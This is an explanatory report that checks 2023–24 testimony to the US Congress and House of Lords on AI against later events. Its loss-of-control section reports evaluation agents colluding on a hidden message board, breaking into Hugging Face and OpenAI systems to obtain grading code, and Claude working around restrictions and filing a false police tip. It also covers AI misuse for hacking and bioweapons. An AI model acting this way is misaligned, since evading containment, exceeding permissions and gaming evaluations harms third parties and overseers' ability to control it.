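Ben Brooks of Stability AI told the Lords that GPT-4 had cost about $100 million to train and develop. In a 2024 study, Epoch AI put the chips and electricity for GPT-4's final training run at about $40 million. Much of the difference comes from salaries, experiments and failed runs, which Epoch AI's figure excludes.

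Grok 4's $490 million training cost was a little below the forecast range, with 14 months left. The 2024 study found that the cost of training leading models was growing by a factor of 2.4 a year. At that rate, the most expensive model would have passed $600 million about three months after Grok 4 and reached roughly $1.4 billion by September 2026. However, this projection is not evidence about any actual model, and the leading developers rarely publish their costs. The verdict is "still open", but the forecast is probably right.

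### The supply of text

Epoch AI also told the Lords that developers would exhaust the high-quality public text, such as books, news and scientific articles, within three years and then turn to lower-quality sources or more inventive techniques. It reasoned that the amount of data used in training was growing by more than 50 per cent a year, while people write good books and articles at a much steadier rate. Russell had told senators in July 2023 that many reports pointed to the same shortage.

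In 2024, Epoch AI revised its forecast and said it expected models to use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. It changed the forecast partly because developers had learned to filter ordinary web pages well enough for them to rival curated sources, and partly because a model can benefit from training on the same text several times.

The second half of Epoch AI's original forecast, that developers would look beyond existing text, has held up better. Developers now generate much of their training material with other models, and they also train by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. Zoubin Ghahramani of Google DeepMind told the Lords that researchers were already working on machine-made data, though he worried that it could degrade the information people rely on. The shortage of existing text has not visibly slowed progress.

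### What the Lords expected by early 2027

The committee published its report on 2 February 2024, so its three-year outlook ends in two months. Most of what it expected has already happened.

| Expectation | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller models will be attractive, and some might run on a smartphone | Google put one on its Pixel 8 Pro phone in December 2023 | Borne out |
| Models will work with other tools, such as web search, email and calculators | Leading models now work as agents that use computers | Borne out |
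| Models may control moving machines | A humanoid robot packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines | Borne out |
| Unexpected leaps in solving real-world problems are possible | Agents now do software jobs that would take a skilled person days | Borne out |
| AI may automate some of the work of developing models | AI writes most of the code at the leading companies | Borne out |
| Memory, complex tasks and error correction will improve somewhat | All three improved a great deal | Borne out |

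The first of these needed no foresight, because Google's phone was on sale two months before the report came out. Brooks deserves more credit, because he told the committee in September 2023 that people would run small models on phones and train them on desktop computers, and that this would matter as much as the race for larger models. He had a commercial reason to say this, since his employer released models that anyone could download, but the committee was right to take him seriously.

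The committee called both moving machines and sudden leaps a "realistic possibility", a phrase British government analysts use for a chance of 40 to 50 per cent. If the committee meant the same, it rated both developments slightly less likely than not. Both happened within three years. Google DeepMind (November 2026) reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that the Mercedes-Benz robot succeeded 96 per cent of the time in a proof of concept. General-purpose language models can do some of this too. Artificial Analysis (November 2026), a benchmarking firm, found in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts at controlling a simulated humanoid.

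The forecast about automated model development was the most understated. The committee wrote that "some automation" might occur and could speed up parts of the work, though with fewer people involved. In 2023 companies used AI mainly to suggest code. Zoë Webster, the head of AI at BT, told the committee that BT was running pilots in which programmers checked each suggestion. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) for 19 September records that the programmers were accepting a high percentage of the suggestions. They rejected some because the suggested code called a software library that did not exist.

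Webster's invented library was an example of hallucination, when a model produces something false but plausible. Lord Hall asked Neil Lawrence whether developers could fix hallucination or whether it was inherent in LLMs. "The jury is out on that," Lawrence said, and the question is still open. Models hallucinate far less than they did in 2023, but they have not stopped, and a model that is usually right can be harder to supervise because people stop checking its answers. Altman raised that worry with senators in May 2023, when he said that better models might lead users to rely less on their own judgement.

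### When human-level AI would arrive

Six witnesses gave Congress a date for AGI or an argument about how far away it was.

| Witness | What they told Congress | Date implied | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gary Marcus, May 2023 | "Not that close"; "maybe let's say it's 50 years" | 2073 | Still open |
| Yoshua Bengio, July 2023 | Could be "within a few years or decades" | 2028 in the case that worried him most | Still open |
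| Stuart Russell, July 2023 | More data and compute alone would probably not be enough | None | Still open |
| Samuel Hammond, December 2023 | Median forecasts ranged from 2026 to 2031 | 2026 to 2031 | 2026 about to fail; 2031 still open |
| Helen Toner, September 2024 | Many insiders expected it in 10 or 20 years, some in 1 to 3 | 2025 to 2044 | Borne out as an account of opinion |
| William Saunders, September 2024 | Plausible in as little as three years | September 2027 | Still open |

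The witnesses used different definitions of AGI. *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) uses OpenAI's, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Russell's definition was stricter: machines that match or exceed people in every relevant dimension. By May 2025 Altman was calling AGI "a weakly defined term". *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025) defines it roughly as a system that can handle increasingly complex problems at human level in many fields. The models of December 2026 arguably meet Altman's description but do not meet Russell's. Whether they meet OpenAI's depends on how much valuable work takes place away from a computer.

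The 2026 date in Samuel Hammond's testimony shows how a forecast can change as people repeat it. Federal Times reported that he gave the current forecast for a system to match or outperform a human as "as soon as 2026". Hammond (2023), in *Written Testimony of Samuel Hammond*, cited two median predictions from Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, and said that the answer depended on the definition. He described AGI as a system that reaches human level at "any task you throw its way". But his footnote for 2026 links to a question about "weak AGI", an easier standard, and only his footnote for 2031 links to one about a general AI system. By his definition, 2026 will end without AGI, though Metaculus users could still be right about 2031.

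At the July 2023 hearing, Senator Blumenthal said he thought all three witnesses agreed that superhuman AI was "perhaps just a couple of years away", but the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript does not support this. Amodei said truly autonomous models would take longer than the two to three years he had given for biological risks, though perhaps not much longer. Bengio said it might take a few years or a couple of decades, because research is impossible to predict.

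Bengio's range for the arrival of human-level AI is so wide that almost any outcome would fit it. It was still informative, because he told senators that he and other leading researchers had previously thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away. Events can test only the short end of the range. He said that about five years would be "really worrisome" because it left too little time to prepare, and those five years end in July 2028.

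Toner (2024) said in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* that she did not know how long there was to prepare. Her main point was that AI companies took AGI seriously while policymakers often treated it as science fiction or marketing. A gap remained two years later. Anthropic (October 2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91 per cent of the staff who answered its survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do.

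She also told senators that nobody had an agreed, scientific way to measure progress towards AGI, a claim that remains largely true. METR published its time horizons six months later, and they have become a widely used measure. But they cover mostly software, and METR now says that models are getting harder to measure.

Of the witnesses who gave their own estimates, Saunders gave the shortest. According to TechTarget, he said significant gaps remained but AGI was plausible within three years, and he cited o1, a model OpenAI had announced days earlier, as a sign of rapid progress. Some forecasters now think his date is realistic. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), by the research group AI Futures Project, says AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. It puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually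 all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

Other forecasters expect a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters (people with unusually good prediction records). The panel answered in April and May, before AI produced the mathematical proofs of the autumn. Because the question covered every such occupation, slow progress in just one could delay the date by years.

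Marcus's estimate of 50 years therefore looks too long to most forecasters, but no event has contradicted it. He offered the number loosely, while explaining to Blumenthal that AGI would eventually replace a large fraction of human jobs. He said more specifically that in 20 years people would look back on the systems of 2023 as unreliable and poor at planning and reasoning, and they already look that way.

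### Russell's missing pieces

Russell named no date, but parts of his explanation of what LLMs lacked can be tested. He thought further scaling was "unlikely by itself to lead to AGI". He said that an LLM had no memory beyond the text in front of it, and that because it produced each piece of output after a fixed number of processing steps, it could not deliberate for long and had difficulty making complex plans. He listed three missing breakthroughs: a consistent internal model of the world, a way to build up learning and discoveries over time, and a way to plan and manage activity over long periods.

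This accurately described the models of July 2023, and he was also right to complain that they could not reliably add long numbers.

Developers then got around the fixed number of steps by training models, such as OpenAI's o1, to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. These models still take a fixed number of steps to produce each piece of text, but they can write thousands of words of reasoning and refer back to them, which lets them notice a mistake or abandon a bad plan. Developers partly solved the memory problem in a similar way, by letting agents keep notes in files and reread them.

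Russell's main forecast is difficult to score because developers increased compute and changed how they trained models at the same time, so nobody has tested whether scaling alone would have been enough. He was less accurate about where the solutions would come from. He thought the core ideas for all three breakthroughs had largely developed outside deep learning, the method behind LLMs, but models that work for many hours on a single job gained that ability mostly through more deep learning.

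His example of something beyond LLMs was LIGO, the observatory that detected gravitational waves from more than a billion light years away after centuries of advances in physics. He wrote that there was "not even the beginning of an idea" how LLMs could do anything similar. AI has not designed and built such an instrument, but his claim has failed. Large teams of agents have solved problems that defeated mathematicians for generations, so researchers now have more than the beginning of an idea of how LLMs can make discoveries that build on earlier work.

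Russell also warned senators against relying on such doubts. He reminded them that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine", and that the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

### New discoveries

In May 2023, Altman said he hoped AI tools would help with new discoveries, cancer and climate change, but he gave no deadline, according to Hendrix's transcript. Each of these hopes should be judged separately.

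The hope has come true in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and whether they can break down is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026) that about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents had found a solution in 88 hours. Their computer-checked proof shows that a fluid under a smooth outside force can reach infinite speed. In November, mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

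Credit for the Navier–Stokes result is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster and Alpöge, who also relied heavily on AI, later released their own proof, without the outside force, which Terence Tao discussed in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (November 2026). Altman had promised only tools that would help people make discoveries, and on either account they did.

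Progress has been slower in medicine. Peter Waggett, IBM's director of research in the UK, told the Lords in September 2023 that using AI to speed up the discovery of drugs and materials would be "very big in the next few years". One way was to have LLMs analyse scientific papers, which researchers could no longer keep up with. Scientists now use LLMs this way. But Waggett's aim was to shorten the time to market, and it is not yet clear whether AI will do that, because a drug that a company began working on in 2023 would normally still be years from approval.

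Hammond was more confident. A week before he testified, Google DeepMind had announced that an AI model had identified 2.2 million new crystals, 380,000 of them stable, which he said was nearly 800 years' worth of knowledge. He told the House that the same pace would "almost surely" come to medicine, and asked whether the Food and Drug Administration could handle 500 or even 50,000 new drugs a year instead of about 50. The agency approved 55 in 2023 and 50 in 2024. Also in 2024, the materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the proposed compounds and found little that was at once new, plausible and useful. Hammond gave no date for the medical boom, so his prediction remains open, but the materials discovery he modeled it on was much weaker than he said.

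Insilico Medicine used AI to design a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, and the early results are encouraging. In a trial published in 2025, patients on the highest dose gained lung capacity while those on a placebo lost some. The trial had only 71 patients and mainly tested safety, so larger trials will have to show whether the drug works.

AI has done least for climate change, the third of Altman's examples. Its clearest contribution in a related field has been to weather forecasting. Jean Innes of the Alan Turing Institute told the Lords she had heard people discuss this use, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI model as part of its regular service in February 2025. Better forecasts help people prepare for storms and heat, but they don't reduce emissions, and the model is a specialised system, not an LLM. There is little evidence so far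 for Altman's hope for climate, though it may still prove right.

### The charge of hype

Leach approached the hearings with the idea of "AI hype", the linguist Emily Bender's term for claims that overstate what the technology does. Leach calls LLMs "stochastic parrots", a phrase Bender and others coined in 2021. Leach argues that however large LLMs get, they do not know or learn anything and "only predict", and that their output copies or mirrors existing work.

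Mathematical results from 2026 contradict the claim about copying. Nobody had written down a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so no model could have copied one. Leach could reply that the systems recombined human techniques, and Buckmaster's complaint would support her if he is right. But human mathematicians also build on other people's techniques, and critics do not usually call their results copies. Legislators can learn what AI can do without settling the philosophical question of whether a model "knows" anything in some deeper sense.

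Leach has a stronger case with another part of Bender's argument, that companies use the success of narrow tools to justify building general ones. AlphaFold, the DeepMind program whose creators shared a Nobel Prize in 2024, predicts the structures of proteins. The crystal finder and the weather model are also specialised. The success of such tools is not necessarily evidence for a witness's promises about chatbots or AGI. Hammond's extrapolation from crystals to all of medicine is the clearest example of this problem in the testimony.

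Altman's statement was cautious, so "hype" describes it poorly. The word fits the benefits people generally expected from AI in medicine and climate much better than those they expected in mathematics and software. A computer can check a proof or a program within minutes, so AI systems can make many attempts and learn from the failures. Testing a drug requires clinical trials, and testing a new material requires making it in a laboratory. Since 2023, sceptics have most often been wrong about fields where results can be checked quickly, and optimists about fields where checking takes years.

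Hammond told the House that President Biden's reporting threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations was roughly 100 times the compute used for GPT-4. Epoch AI estimates that it was about five times as much. He also predicted, correctly, that no company would deploy a model above the threshold for a year or more. xAI's Grok 3 became the first in February 2025, 14 months after he spoke, although a hundredfold gap would have implied a considerably longer wait.

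## Claims about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control

Many of the witnesses who expected fast progress also warned that AI could help people make biological weapons, that it would make hacking easier, and that developers might lose control of it. Since then, researchers have run controlled trials, companies have reported how criminals misuse their models, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company.

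### Biological weapons

Amodei gave the senators three versions of his warning about biological attacks. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he wrote that AI might supply all the missing pieces within two to three years "if appropriate guardrails and mitigations are not put in place". He left out that condition in his opening remarks. Later in the hearing, according to Hendrix's transcript, he said these risks were "likely to come in two to three years". The written version is the most careful, so it is the fairest to score.

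Amodei used "missing pieces" to mean expert knowledge that people could not get from Google or textbooks. He expected AI to supply it because of three trends. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Together, these trends would increase the effective computing power used in training 6- to 20-fold a year.

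That reasoning supports only the claim about what AI will be able to do. Actual attacks also depend on materials, equipment, practical skill and the wish to kill, so claims about them need to be judged separately.

Anthropic did not publish the study behind Amodei's description of the 2023 models as incomplete and unreliable helpers, though he offered senators a private briefing. Public trials from the period are consistent with his description. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested 100 people and found that GPT-4 made them at most slightly more accurate than the internet alone, a difference that could have been due to chance. The think tank RAND had teams plan attacks with and without an LLM and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were.

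The results changed with the models of 2025. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an Anthropic trial in which people's results improved 2.53-fold with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70-fold with the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. The trial tested only written plans, so it did not measure whether people could carry them out.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under stricter protections than it had used before. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* says the company had not determined whether the model needed them, but could no longer clearly rule it out. Separate programs check requests and answers in real time and block a narrow class of weapons information. Anthropic also added more than 100 security measures against theft of the model's weights, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems. In July 2025 OpenAI took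 a similar step with ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can operate a computer. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and was acting as a precaution.

Both companies therefore thought, two years after Amodei spoke, that the danger he described was real enough to protect against. OpenAI's decision is the more independent evidence, because Anthropic was in effect judging its own chief executive's forecast. Neither decision shows that the models had become as dangerous as he described.

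The best test of practical help is in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work alone on tasks that together model how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had the leading models of summer 2025, with safety filters switched off. Four of 77 people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with five of 76 without it.

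So few people finished that the researchers could not rule out a fairly large effect in either direction. The people with AI did have a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 stages tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Models often gave wrong answers on the more specialised steps, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

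Others, like Amodei, had expected a larger effect. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists to predict the trial's results. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, says many experts had predicted a larger effect.

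The effect is much larger on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with LLMs also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. Nearly 90 per cent of participants said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

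Much of the disagreement is about how far the need for hands-on skill protects the public once the knowledge is easy to get. RAND's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* argues that people overrate this barrier, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who succeeded in a complicated piece of chemistry to build an explosive. Hong and colleagues' results suggest otherwise, at least for beginners working alone. Automation may also reduce the need for hands-on skill. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, found that leading models matched or exceeded experts, and that one model could write and run instructions for a laboratory robot that completed a standard procedure.

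Beginners may also be the wrong people to study. *LLMs didn't help novices build viruses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, prompted the objection that help to experts matters more and will come sooner. The objection fits Amodei's testimony, since the "many more actors" he mentioned to the senators include people with a biology degree who lack one specialist skill. Public trials have mostly not tested such people.

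The bigger gap is that Hong and colleagues used models from a year before Amodei's deadline, and nobody has published a laboratory trial of similar size with the models of mid-2026. In November 2026 the American developer Reflection compared its new model, Beam, with the Chinese model Kimi K3. Its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither gave novices material help. But the exercise was entirely on paper, with few participants and one extreme result, and Reflection's own laboratory trials are at an early stage. Benchmark results have also become harder to interpret. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer distinguish one model from the next, and that recent gains were concentrated in the difficult tasks thought most relevant to real risks.

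Amodei's capability claim has partly held up. AI now supplies a good deal of the specialised knowledge he said it would, but no public evidence shows that it can supply all of it or that an untrained person could use it.

Nobody has publicly documented a large biological attack since he spoke, with or without AI. But hundreds of users have asked chatbots how to make pathogens more dangerous, and in several cases the models gave detailed answers, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation covered by the Norwegian technology site Digi.no in *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026). Elgan (2026) makes a stronger claim in *Rogue actors are already creating bioweapons using AI*, based on a misuse report from Anthropic. However, the article refers to "attempts", and its leading example is a Yemeni group's work on missiles.

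The absence of an attack does not show that Amodei was wrong, because companies added safeguards. It also does not show that the safeguards worked, since the best open-weight models are only some months behind the frontier and no attack has involved them either. Amodei also told Senator Hawley to aim for 2025 or 2026 in putting restraints on AI, or "we're gonna have a really bad time", a warning too vague to check.

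### Cyberattacks

Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee in autumn 2023 that LLMs made attackers more efficient and lowered the barriers to entry, but did not give them major new abilities. The committee added that even moderate gains could be costly against badly prepared targets. It cited the 2017 WannaCry attack, which hit 30 per cent of NHS trusts and cost £92 million without any help from LLMs.

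Anley was describing the present, and evidence from the following months bore him out. In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI reported that hackers linked to Russia, China, Iran and North Korea had used LLMs for research, translation and routine programming. The companies had not found a significant attack that depended on the models.

The committee cited a 2023 assessment in which the British government judged that generative AI was unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025. Tests showed fast progress towards full automation. The government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024.

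Criminals and spies were making similar progress. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms. In November it reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the same tool to attack about 30 organisations and had got into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work. People still chose the targets and made a handful of decisions in each attack, and Claude sometimes reported stolen passwords that did not work. Some security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little detail for others to check its account.

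The government's forecast therefore held, but only narrowly. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many of the world's open-weight models, without being told to. A reader who took the forecast to mean that automated hacking was a distant prospect would have had about seven months from the end of 2025 to prepare.

Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, gave a more worried answer than Anley. When Lord Hall asked about the next three years, she listed "the proliferation of large-scale sophisticated cyberattacks" among the short-term risks, according to the transcript from the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Those three years ended in September 2026. By then AI had taken a leading part in at least one large espionage campaign, one wave of extortion and the Hugging Face break-in. Her warning is partly borne out.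 These cases show that the risk was real, but they are few, and the public record has no clear count of how common such attacks have become, so "proliferation" is not yet established.

Anley and Innes do not really contradict each other. Anley was right about the tools of 2023, which later changed, as Innes said they would. A committee that heard only Anley might have concluded that its existing defences needed just a little strengthening.

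### Loss of control

Russell and Bengio were less concerned about attackers using AI than about AI systems that might act against the wishes of everyone involved, including their developers. Seven weeks later, Dally, NVIDIA's chief scientist, told the same subcommittee that uncontrollable AGI was "science fiction".

| Witness | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Russell, July 2023 | AI systems might break into other computers or copy themselves, so they need a kill switch | Borne out for break-ins; still open for copying |
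| Bengio, July 2023 | AI could cause harm unintentionally, by developing strategies that conflict with human values | Borne out, on a small scale |
| Amodei, July 2023 | Developers will probably at least once test a system, think it safe and be wrong | Borne out |
| Dally, September 2023 | Uncontrollable AGI is science fiction | Borne out for 2023 |
| Dally, September 2023 | People will always decide how much decision-making power to give AI | Contradicted |

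None of these claims came with a date, so events could show that a warning was right but not yet that it was wrong.

The most important event is the Hugging Face break-in, which happened while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in what it believed was a sealed environment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored rather than to steal the answers.

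The same test led to a second breach, this time of OpenAI's own research computers. According to OpenAI's account, which Mowshowitz quotes in *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents built on other agents' work on 19 July to run commands on those computers. They changed the evaluation's settings and retrieved its private grading code. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". California sued the company in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, November 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*).

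Russell had told the senators that the problem was like that of King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. A system with a badly specified objective can do harm while performing well by that objective. Agents that attack a company to find out how they are graded come close to this. Russell had also asked for a kill switch that developers must use "if systems break into other computers", so he had described this type of incident three years before it happened.

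The break-in fell far short of the outcome that most worried him and Bengio, in which people permanently lose power to AI. The agents were seeking information about a test, OpenAI stopped them, and there is no sign that they were trying to gain lasting influence. The case shows that capable agents will sometimes cross boundaries their developers set, and that hundreds of them can cooperate in doing so, but not how a more capable system with a larger aim would behave.

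*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. In July the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam, so it did no damage, but Anthropic took two months to find and report it, which the police called "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

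OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August. Then a research model gained limited internet access, and the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) says that frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, that the company's strongest models continually test the barriers, and that a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. That system is close to Russell's kill switch, but no law requires it, and it works only if somebody notices the problem and gives the order.

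The second lapse came two months after the first, when OpenAI already had good reason to be careful. This supports what Amodei told Senator Blumenthal in 2023, that developers would "at least once, and unfortunately, perhaps repeatedly" think a system was safe and then find out it wasn't. He also said, correctly, that AutoGPT, an early attempt to turn chatbots into agents, worked badly but might be "a taste of the future".

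Dally argued that AI is a computer program, limited by its training, its inputs and the kind of output it can produce, so people will always choose how much power to give it. He was correct that nobody had an uncontrollable AGI in September 2023. His defenders could add that OpenAI chose to train agents to hack, gave them the computers to do it, and later shut them down. But the agents took access to Hugging Face's systems that neither company had chosen to give them, and one clear exception is enough to contradict "always." Dally's employer sells most of the chips used to train such models, so it had an interest in senators not fearing them.

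Bengio also told the senators that the right regulation could cut the probability of a rogue AI "by maybe a factor of a hundred". Nobody knows the probability with or without regulation, so the claim cannot be checked.

### Catastrophe and extinction

The same difficulty affects the answers to Schumer's p(doom) question. Outsiders know only about the zeros that Russell remembered hearing from people with money at stake. Russell and Bengio presumably gave higher figures, since both had signed a public statement that year calling for the world to take the risk of extinction from AI seriously.

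Amodei testified that he and the heads of other major AI companies had signed the same statement. Executives who warn about extinction may have commercial reasons for doing so, but they do not fit Russell's pattern of interested parties answering zero.

No answer to Schumer's question can be judged right or wrong. The question had no date and no agreed definition of doom, and humanity's survival so far is compatible with every answer below 100 per cent. Zero is the hardest to defend because it leaves no room for error. The incidents of 2026 did not come near catastrophe, but they make it harder to argue that developers could never lose control.

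In February 2024, the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee made claims that are easier to check because they include definitions and dates. It defined a catastrophe as an event with more than 1,000 deaths, more than 2,000 casualties or tens of billions of pounds in damage. It judged that AI was not likely to cause one in the UK within three years, though it could not rule this out. No such event has happened, and with two months left, the judgement will very probably prove correct. The committee deserves only modest credit, because most years pass without a disaster on that scale from any new technology.

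The committee also concluded that LLMs would at first make existing crimes easier instead of creating new kinds of danger. It expected the most immediate threats to cause minor to moderate damage, which it defined as up to 200 deaths or hundreds of millions of pounds. Much of what followed fits this view. *US investigators got AI chatbots to plan mass-casualty, power grid attacks* (Meyer, 2026) reported that federal investigators posing as ordinary users got help from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in planning a bombing and an attack on the electricity grid. *Tell me how to make a bomb*, from the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), opens with a teenager in Montreal whom police arrested in August on suspicion of planning a school attack, allegedly with AI's help. The Hugging Face break-in does not fit, because no criminal was behind it, so the committee's judgement is only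 partly borne out.

The committee called wider concerns about existential risk (a threat to human life worldwide) "exaggerated". Phil Blunsom, chief scientist of the AI company Cohere, had told it that he did "not see a strong existential risk from large language models". Russell repeated his view that LLMs could not yet carry out long-term plans, which he said an AI system would need to do to overcome human resistance. But he could not say with any certainty that researchers would take more than 20 years to fix this. Agents can now work for a day or more on one job and coordinate with hundreds of others, so the weakness in long-term planning that reassured the committee is much smaller than it was.

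The committee's probabilities are also hard to reconcile, probably because it used the words loosely. It called the chance of an existential catastrophe "remote", said it was almost certain that none would occur within three years, and thought it "highly likely" that none would within ten. British government analysts use "remote chance" for anything up to about 5 per cent and "highly likely" for 80 to 90 per cent. By those definitions, the committee would have left a 10 to 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe by 2034, which is too high for concern about it to be called exaggerated.

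The judgement that concern is exaggerated cannot be checked, because it depends on how much concern is proper. The committee's hope that such concern would decline as understanding grew has been contradicted. Public attention to the risk surged in September 2026 after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*.

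When peers debated the report of the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee on 21 November 2024, the Liberal Democrat Lord Strasburger complained that it gave existential risk only seven of its 259 paragraphs. He said tight international rules might limit deliberate misuse, but he could see no obvious answer to AI systems that became more intelligent than people and pursued their own goals, and he was not willing to rely on hope. He said he had asked Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had left Google to speak freely, for some good news, and Hinton had replied, "It's a good time to be 76".

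Strasburger mainly argued that because extinction is irreversible, even a very small probability of it justifies spending a good deal to reduce the risk, much as homeowners insure against fires they do not expect. This argument does not depend on AI being likely to escape control, so the committee's low estimate did not rebut it. He was less fair when he mocked the report for offering comfort for only three years, since it had also covered the next ten.

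Lord Knight, a Labour peer who joined the committee after it had finished the report, agreed that a catastrophe was not imminent. But he thought the risk needed a regulatory response now, as in medicine and defence, because more capable systems would be far more dangerous than existing ones.

Baroness Stowell, the committee's chair, defended its overall assessment. She said AI would not cause the collapse of society that the gloomiest commentators expected, and that the greatest danger was failing to seize its opportunities. But she wanted mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models, and the committee had called it naive in its report to rely on a few companies' voluntary commitments. She also asked for better early warning of catastrophic risks, particularly as AI became more autonomous. In 2023 the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, had told the committee that no agreed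 warning signs existed.

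## Claims about disinformation, deepfakes, fraud and discrimination

Angela McLean told the Lords in 2023 that she was "extremely worried" about AI-made disinformation and wanted a campaign to prepare the public, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. American, British and European elections were all due within about a year, so witnesses in Washington and London expected an early test of how much AI could distort an election.

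### What witnesses expected in elections

Altman told the Senate in May 2023 that one of his greatest concerns was models' ability to persuade people through "interactive disinformation", meaning false claims made in conversation with one person at a time. He also expected people to adapt, as they had to Photoshop. Marcus was more pessimistic, saying in Hendrix's transcript that outsiders would use AI to affect elections and that chatbots would shape people's opinions without their noticing.

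That September the Senate Rules Committee, which handles election law, also heard from sceptics, according to the transcript on Hendrix's site, Tech Policy Press. Trevor Potter, a former chairman of the Federal Election Commission, warned that AI could leave voters unable to tell who was really speaking. Ari Cohn, a free speech lawyer at the think tank TechFreedom, replied that nothing indicated that deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, audio or video of things that never happened) would change how people voted. Neil Chilson of Utah State University's Center for Growth and Opportunity argued that even with AI, propagandists' main obstacle was still getting their material in front of people.

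| Witness | Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Marcus, May 2023 | Outsiders will use AI to affect elections | Borne out for use; no proof that it changed a result |
| Altman, May 2023 | One-to-one persuasion by AI is a serious concern for 2024 | Partly borne out |
| Cohn, September 2023 | No indication that deepfakes change votes | Borne out for 2024 |
| Chilson, September 2023 | Distribution is the bottleneck | Borne out for 2024 |
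| Lyric Jain, autumn 2023 | $1,000 can now buy material comparable to a $10 million campaign's | Partly borne out |
| McLean, autumn 2023 | "Extremely worried" | Not checkable |
| David Scanlan, April 2024 | A fake Biden call did not seem to affect a primary | Borne out |
| Rijul Gupta, April 2024 | AI will make as much as 90 per cent of online content by 2030 | Still open |

### The fake Biden call

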